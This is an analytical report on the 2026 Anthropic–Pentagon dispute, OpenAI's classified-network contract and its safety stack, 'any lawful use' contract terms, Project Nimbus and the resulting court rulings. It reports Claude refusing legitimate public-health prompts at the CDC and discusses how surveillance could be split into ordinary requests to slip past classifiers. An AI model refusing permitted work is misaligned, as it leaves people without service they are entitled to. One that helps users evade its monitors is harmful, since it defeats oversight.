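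JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported that the ministry had also moved some of its cloud systems from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, and was expected to seek a smaller contract with Microsoft in late 2026. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel under the Nimbus programme, which was meant to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

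Microsoft has promised stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies, further reviews when circumstances change, and better guidance for staff. It has also given employees an anonymous way to report suspected misuse. The reviews before signing are probably the most useful of these, because a host can ask what the storage is for while the customer still needs its agreement. Microsoft had that kind of control in late 2023, when Israel had to ask for emergency help with rescuing hostages and Microsoft approved some requests and refused others.

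### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

In the March 2026 memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon's Emil Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, denied this in a court filing, stating that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working", according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April the company told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see how the military used its models.

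The district court set out how Claude reaches a military system:

1. Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of people and of other models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
3. Once the model is running, it doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.
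4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

Anthropic also can't read the prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a score for how risky each prompt looks, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring system can't block anything. The court described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit".

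Most of this evidence came from Anthropic's executives, who had an interest in showing that the company was harmless. But the Pentagon controls the systems and was better placed than anyone to prove them wrong. It had begun auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious software and did not report finding any to the court. On 17 March Michael stated that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of updates, and the government later offered no evidence that Anthropic could affect a running model. That makes the technical point about as certain as a public court record can, although ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) shows that this didn't settle the legal dispute.

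The same evidence weakens Anthropic's claims about enforcement. If the company can't see prompts or risk scores, its reported confidence that the military had always complied with its policy can't have come from monitoring.

Before handing over a model, Anthropic can train it to refuse certain requests, and those refusals remain in the weights wherever the model runs. Anthropic can also decline to supply the next version, which matters because a model can look outdated within a year.

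By the July 2026 hearing, the government's main concern was what Anthropic might build into a future model. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the hearing, reports government lawyer James Harlow's argument that the military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications but can't inspect an AI model the same way. He said Anthropic could add a guardrail with each update, possibly without telling the Pentagon. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that this was true of every leading AI company. He added that a saboteur would promise anything to get the contract and would hardly start a public argument about usage limits.

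Harlow's concern is reasonable, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. But it doesn't apply to limits that the Pentagon knows about before it installs the model.

Harlow's best example involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. In 2025 its staff used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and nobody showed that the refusals were malicious. The example shows that training a model to refuse is a crude way to enforce a usage policy, because a question about a dangerous virus can look much the same whether it comes from a public health official or a terrorist.

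### OpenAI's safety stack at the Pentagon

OpenAI claims far more control over its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after OpenAI signed the deal, lists three uses the company would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also criticised other AI developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit largely supports that criticism.

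OpenAI's alternative has three main parts. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs its own safety stack, which includes classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs for signs of forbidden use. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its three limits.

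Keeping the models in the cloud rules out some uses, because a drone that loses its connection during an attack can't get instructions from a model in a data centre. But OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device itself seems too strong. A remote model could instruct a weapon that stays connected, or choose targets for weapons elsewhere. To prevent those uses, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff and its contract.

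Surveillance would be harder for a classifier to recognise. Suppose an analyst gives the model 500 names and asks it to match them to addresses. The request may not show which people are American, how the agency got the list or what it will do with the result. An agency could also divide a large surveillance project into thousands of ordinary requests to translate a message or summarise a file. OpenAI would have to examine many requests together to see the pattern, and it hasn't said whether its cleared staff can do that. It also hasn't published how many cleared staff it has, what they may read or whom they may tell.

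OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and ties several restrictions to existing legislation, so whether a request crosses the company's limits can also depend on the law. A classifier can flag a suspicious request, but somebody still has to decide whether it is legal. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions". His statement leaves them free to report a breach but makes it less clear what they may do about one.

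Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon announced it was dropping Anthropic, while a competitor was taking over the work, so he was not a neutral judge. Neither he nor OpenAI has published evidence of how well the safety layer works.

### Who prevails when a classifier blocks a lawful use

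Tillipman thinks the safety stack could be the deal's most meaningful protection, because it could stop a forbidden use before it happens. But she objects that the published terms also allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. She asks "which provision controls" if the safety stack blocks a lawful use.

If OpenAI prevails, the Pentagon doesn't really have permission for every lawful use. If the Pentagon prevails, OpenAI has to change or switch off a safeguard, and it no longer has the "full discretion" it claims over its safety stack. If the full contract doesn't settle the question, OpenAI has the advantage for the first few minutes because the request has already failed, but the Pentagon can then threaten to take its business elsewhere.

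Tillipman thinks the Pentagon's January strategy memo suggests how it would answer, because the memo tells officials to use models without usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. She thinks this could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told employees he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. By his account, then, the government's acceptance of the safety stack depends partly on OpenAI having better models than its competitors.

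The two deals seem inconsistent with the Pentagon's stated fear. Officials called Anthropic dangerous because it might interfere with a running model, but Anthropic couldn't do that. OpenAI says that it runs the safeguards around its models and can update them, so it may have more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic ever had. Tillipman suggests the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's contract because it let the government interpret the limits, which removed the risk that the company would cut off the system during an operation. The contract may remove that risk, but it is less clear that the risk is gone if OpenAI can change its classifiers by itself.

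### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that the Pentagon released in a freedom of information lawsuit. The document, numbered P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. It required the company to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". This raised further questions about how strict OpenAI's safeguards were.

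OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had reasons to doubt this. It had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version numbered P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer, and days later said the document wasn't final. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no date.

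The signed page shows that OpenAI agreed to a document numbered P00003, but not that the document still contained the disputed phrase. Two versions of a contract can easily have the same number during negotiations, and government offices sometimes release the wrong files. OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the final contract could disprove it, but neither side had produced that contract when The Intercept published its report. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the Pentagon blacked out all of the section's text.

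Both sides say the Pentagon wanted the phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant a model that doesn't refuse legitimate military questions, which would be a reasonable request after the health agency's trouble with Claude. A model that rarely refuses could still run behind strict classifiers, so the phrase alone wouldn't disprove OpenAI's claim to have a working safety stack. But OpenAI would have to rely more on its classifiers and staff.

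### Why customers refuse monitoring

Armed forces have good reasons to keep developers from reading their prompts. A request to compare landing sites could reveal a planned raid, and a series of questions about one person could expose an informant. Logs that leave a classified network would give foreign spies another target, and any connection that lets a developer shut down a model might let an attacker do the same. Security clearances for the developer's staff reduce the risk of leaks, but every person who can read the logs still adds some risk.

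Foreign governments have a further reason to avoid monitoring by a developer or host, which may have to obey another country's courts and regulators. This concern was part of the reason for Israel's Nimbus programme. A European ministry might also hesitate to let an American company examine its intelligence work, even if it had no intention of breaking the company's rules.

Civilian customers want confidentiality too. A hospital can't let every software supplier browse its patients' records, and a law firm has to protect what its clients tell it. Smith defended Microsoft's refusal to open customer files partly on business grounds, because customers buy services they can trust. If Microsoft had opened the files in the Unit 8200 case, its investigators might have listened to private calls that Palestinians had never agreed to have recorded, again invading the privacy of the people the monitoring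 was meant to protect.

These reasons justify limiting who reads the logs, but not going without checks. Claude Gov already produces risk scores that stay on the customer's side. An agency could let an inspector with the right clearance review the highest scores and tell Anthropic only whether they had found a breach. The inspector would need some independence from the unit under review. Anthropic would have to trust a finding it couldn't check, but it would still learn more than it does now.

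### Acting before the harm or after it

A technical control can prevent a forbidden use, while a contract usually gives the developer a remedy only after the use happens. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute with the government must typically keep working and seek compensation later. Any decision may come months or years after the event, and the remedy is usually money for the company, which does nothing for a person whom an agency wrongly tracked.

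OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violated the terms. Termination might prevent further misuse, but it can't undo a strike or a surveillance operation. A developer may also be unable to terminate in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become dependent on Claude. According to the report, they were so dependent that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

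Technical controls have other weaknesses. They screen requests by appearance, so they can block a doctor and miss a spy who asks for one small thing at a time. They can also fail in the middle of an operation, as Pentagon officials feared. A contract can make finer distinctions, such as allowing surveillance only with a court order, because the people who apply it know the circumstances.

A developer also needs a contract to keep its technical controls in place. It can lose its classifiers at the next renewal if the contract doesn't give it the right to run them. The contract also needs a procedure for disputes, because otherwise the side with more bargaining power decides what happens after the first serious refusal. The procedure could let a senior officer override a block in an emergency, provided that the officer records the reason and a cleared inspector reviews it within days. The Pentagon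 could then continue an operation without waiting for OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI would find out if overrides had become routine. OpenAI's published terms include no such procedure.

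## Governments that demand any lawful use

A developer can negotiate over monitoring and emergency overrides only if the government accepts that a supplier may restrict how it uses a system. Some governments reject this and ask for "any lawful use", a contract standard that lets them use the system for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's policy forbids it. If the developer agrees, the government doesn't need a workaround to avoid the policy's restrictions on lawful uses.

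### Project Nimbus

Israel obtained something close to this standard years before the Pentagon asked for it. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies, including the military. A finance ministry lawyer said that year that the terms barred the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott or refusing to serve particular parts of the government.

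In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published more detail from leaked Israeli government documents. They reported that Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access would face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract.

Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus accept its terms, though The Intercept reported in 2024 that these were a version adjusted for Israel. Google's statement and the leaked documents can both be accurate. The contract could ban the ministries from using Nimbus for violence but deny Google its fastest remedy, which is to suspend a ministry that ignores the ban. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether they kept a slower remedy, such as a right to claim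 damages.

Microsoft also bid for Nimbus, but its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands, according to the Guardian's sources. In 2025 Microsoft was still free to cut off services to Unit 8200 over the stored phone calls. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the calls to Amazon's cloud. If it did, and if Nimbus covers that storage, Amazon could cut off its services only by breaching its contract.

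### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

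Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons, an objection that better models could remove. It opposed mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", a problem that would grow as models improve.

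Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

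Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here".

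OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and amended it in early March after criticism of its surveillance terms. Google agreed to any lawful use in April. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By then the department had many alternatives to a developer that objected.

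### The wording of OpenAI's limits

OpenAI agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes" but says its contract still rules out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whether the contract rules them out depends on a few phrases in the clauses OpenAI has published.

The weapons clause says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it lets the department decide what level is appropriate. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even where the directive allowed the weapon.

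The March amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...".

The opening phrase could mean that the department will obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that it will refrain only as far as the law already requires, in which case the clause adds nothing. The amendment's next sentence favours the first reading. In it, the department says it understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. American law leaves agencies considerable freedom to buy such data, so that sentence would have little purpose if the clause only repeated the law, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. But the clause would have been safer for OpenAI without the opening phrase, which a government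 lawyer could cite to defend a lawful surveillance programme.

The word "intentionally" leaves a bigger gap. Intelligence agencies that target foreigners routinely collect messages from Americans who talk to them. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign suspect's contacts and the summary profiles twelve Americans, the analyst may not have intended to monitor any of them. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude could collect more about Americans than the user meant it to in this way. OpenAI's wording mostly doesn't cover such cases. Including the word is reasonable, since an agency can't promise that no American's name will ever appear in a foreign intercept. But a duty to delete or mask such material would have solved that problem and still given those Americans some protection.

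The clause also does not protect everyone in the United States. In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student on a visa would not be covered.

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stand today, so the government can't loosen the contract's limits by changing those laws and policies later. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. The weapons clause cites the directive by its date, January 2023, which suggests the parties meant that edition. The phrase "applicable laws" has no date, and a reader would normally take it to mean the laws in force when someone uses the system. If Congress later repealed a surveillance limit, OpenAI would have to rely on the rest of the contract to show that the old limit still applied. Tying the contract to current law wouldn't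 prevent stricter limits, because a stricter new statute would bind the department whatever the contract said.

Even if a contract fixes the applicable law as of a certain date, someone has to interpret that law. Executive-branch lawyers sometimes do this in classified opinions, which OpenAI would struggle to dispute without seeing them.

In the amendment, the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. This limit is easier to check, because OpenAI can tell which agency has an account much more easily than it can tell why an analyst wants a list of names.

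Outsiders still can't read these clauses in context. The Pentagon released its AI contracts to The Intercept in September 2026 but blacked out parts of OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, including the section on "Mission Models". A redacted provision could widen or narrow any of the published ones.

### Bought location data

A developer's policy can forbid a lawful use, and the use of location data from phone apps is a clear example. Many apps record where a phone is, and brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data from brokers and didn't read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data that anyone can buy. Courts have not settled whether the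 agency's reading is correct.

Suppose a defence agency that follows this view buys a year of records for an American city. One analyst asks a model to trace a named citizen's movements. Another asks it to list every phone that was near a protest, with the address where each phone is at night.

| Rule in the contract | Tracing one citizen | Identifying everyone near a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use, with no other limit | Allowed, on the agency's view of the law | Allowed, on the agency's view of the law |
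| Anthropic's public usage policy | Forbidden without consent | Forbidden without consent |
| The two limits Anthropic kept for the Pentagon | Probably allowed, since the ban covers only mass surveillance | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's March amendment | Forbidden on the natural reading | Forbidden on the natural reading, though the agency could argue that it wasn't tracking anyone in particular |

As written, OpenAI's amendment protects a single citizen better than the limit that Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over. But the amendment, unlike Anthropic's limit, opens with a phrase about applicable laws and depends on what the analyst intended. Neither developer could count on detecting either request.

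The example also shows why "lawful" is a weaker standard than it sounds. Congress has debated for years whether to require warrants for data that agencies buy, but it has not passed a law. Until it does, an agency can treat buying the data without a warrant as lawful, and a contract for any lawful use lets it use the model on that data.

### Two designations in two courts

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two designation letters in March, each based on a different statute. According to the law firm Jones Walker, only one letter was before the California court, and Anthropic challenged the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The statutes look similar, but their differences affected the outcome.

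| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
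| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and stop using Claude, but objected to everything it had done beyond that.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. Officials mentioned a supply chain risk only after the disagreement became public. Hegseth then attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his risk assessment.

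The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the government had undermined this argument by telling her that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk either.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute. She read the words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" to mean covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had openly told its customer what it would not permit. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so it had to argue that it couldn't trust this particular company. In Lin's view, a supplier doesn't become a potential enemy because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

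The Pentagon's procedure was also flawed. Officials gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, although a short exchange could have corrected their belief that the company could switch Claude off remotely. The statute requires officials to consider milder measures, but nothing in the record showed that they had. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. Lin thought the stated reasons were a pretext, citing Michael's "very close" email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos.

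### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority viewed the same events as a contract dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas first noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The disagreement over a military operation abroad had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The court also wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic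 does it". On these readings, a company that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates it so as to deny a function, even if the company's motives are good.

Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the military is running it. The majority thought this didn't matter much, because the Pentagon will need newer versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's remark that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

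The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the court added that Hegseth's post, though insulting, was mainly about that refusal.

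The D.C. Circuit has the better account of the timing. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract. But the dispute was already in the newspapers, and the timing doesn't explain why he tried to stop Anthropic from doing business with companies whose work had nothing to do with the military. Lin's explanation, that he wanted to make an example of the company, accounts for that better.

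The majority's argument about refusals is weaker than it first appears. The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, whereas Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon existed only in a contract. The majority therefore had to rely on what Anthropic might train into a later version, but that uncertainty exists with every developer. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is equally true of GPT and Gemini.

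### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about the meaning of the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and she thought the rest of the list limited the word to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. A limit that the buyer can read before signing is neither subversive nor deceptive, and in her view Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She didn't rule on the free speech claim because she had decided the case on the statute.

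Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. The majority's definition could cover a great deal of ordinary software. For example, a mapping program that its maker designed to stop working when the licence expires also denies a function.

In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in this statute after writing "an adversary" in the earlier one. The Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But this second safeguard means little if courts accept a finding as brief as the one here. The majority allowed the Secretary to make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude, but that reasoning could justify nearly any exclusion, since an inquiry would almost always take longer.

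The two rulings conflict over whether the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic's speech, since both courts considered largely the same statements from the same week. They don't formally conflict over the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, it argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

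The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

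### How the designation reached contractors and hosts

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have had the widest effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the American military, so a ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic" would have required each of them to give up either the military or Anthropic as a customer. Amazon's and Google's clouds had brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue the year before. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order, but it never withdrew the order, and Lin ruled it unlawful. By then, several law firms had advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

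The formal designation has a narrower legal effect. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon refuse to buy from Anthropic and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and told them to write the prohibition into every current and future contract with defence companies. A contractor that sells the same software to the army and to a bank would have to remove Claude only from the army's version.

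Many companies can't separate their work so neatly. An engineer may have used Claude to write code that now runs in both versions. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product", and that some would have to redesign what they sold to the government. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping may cost a cautious company less than proving which lines of code a model wrote.

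The effects spread beyond defence. A partner whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. Officials at the State Department wrote that they should "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. It gave these estimates while asking a court for help, but the government offered no evidence against them. The D.C. Circuit had described the harm as "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the designation in April.

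Unlike a usage policy, the designation comes from the agency, and every contractor wants to keep the agency's business. Contractors therefore pass the ban along quickly and tend to apply it more widely than the law requires. An agency could impose a use restriction the same way if it wanted to. For example, the Pentagon could require every contractor to keep purchased location data out of its AI products, and it would have far more success than Anthropic or OpenAI could.

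### The standard for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar standard for civilian agencies in its March 2026 draft clause, but the revised draft limits the licence to the contract's purposes and scope of work.

Suppose a housing agency buys a model to summarise tenants' complaints, and a year later wants it to guess which tenants are in the country illegally. Under the March draft, the agency could have gone ahead if the law allowed, and the vendor could not have kept a policy-based refusal. Under the revised draft, the agency would need to show that the new task fell within the contract or negotiate a change. The vendor would then learn about the plan and could object.

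The revision doesn't protect the tenants if an immigration agency lists tracking in the scope of work from the beginning and the vendor accepts, as one that wanted the sale might. The revision mostly prevents an agency from expanding its use without asking. That still differs meaningfully from the Pentagon's approach, under which the vendor agrees in advance to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

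### Whether vendors should be able to refuse

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His argument is serious, despite the insults that came with it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a defence secretary or cut the budget, but nobody elected Amodei. If a few companies control a technology that armies need, they could use contracts to settle questions about war and privacy that a democracy should settle by law.

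Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* makes a version of this argument without taking the Pentagon's side. It calls company use restrictions "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. It accepts that such restrictions are common and usually legal, but argues that people should hesitate over restrictions that concern basic questions of privacy and national security. Voters have no say in whether a company sets limits or abandons them, and it can abandon them whenever it likes, as Google did when it dropped its pledge on weapons in a blog post.

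But refusing to supply something is different from vetoing it. Anthropic could not stop the military from building autonomous weapons with another company's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. "Veto" would much better describe a monopolist's refusal, and the Pentagon ended Claude's monopoly on classified networks within months.

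The appeal to elected officials is also weaker when they haven't made a decision. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the military to run AI over purchased location records for a whole city, largely because the law is older than the technology. Under an "any lawful use" term, lawyers at the agency that wants the data will usually be the first to decide whether this is legal, and they may do so in secret. If a developer refuses, Congress can still authorise the use later, and the agency can find another supplier in the meantime.

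The democratic argument therefore gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which both courts agreed it could do. It gives much less support to excluding a supplier from every defence contractor's work. If the Pentagon punishes open refusals this way, the officials who are supposed to decide will hear fewer objections from the people who know the models best. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic told the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A smaller developer that depends on two or three defence contractors would probably give in before anyone outside the negotiations learned of its objections.

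## Laws and human rights standards that apply whatever a company has promised

Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance restricted the Pentagon only to the extent that it agreed to them. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen argues that contracts like these can't replace public rules, and points out that neither company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Neither contract would protect a German whose calls an American agency analyses, even if the agency followed every clause.

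Companies in the value chain also have duties that don't come from a developer's policy. Human rights standards apply to almost every company, but no court enforces them. Regulators enforce statutes, but these cover much less of the chain, particularly when the customer is an army.

### Causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, set out what governments expect of companies. They aren't a treaty and create no legal duties. The United Nations says companies' responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations". Under the principles, a company that lets a government use its model for anything lawful still has to consider whether a lawful use would violate people's rights.

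What a company should do depends on its relation to the harm:

- If it causes harm by its own actions, it should stop and repair the damage.
- If it contributes to harm that somebody else causes, it should end its contribution, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to repair the damage.
- If it hasn't contributed, but a business relationship directly links its products, services or operations to the harm, it should try to prevent or reduce the harm. The principles don't expect it to pay for repairs.

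Leverage is the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is causing the harm. A developer may have leverage because the customer wants its next model, and a hosting company may have it because it runs the servers. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for instance by working with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing how severe the abuse is, how much it depends on the relationship, and whether leaving would hurt people.

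The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, uses the same three relations in its guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD calls its standards voluntary. In February 2026 it published guidance on applying them to AI, written for cloud companies and investors as well as developers and users (OECD 2026).

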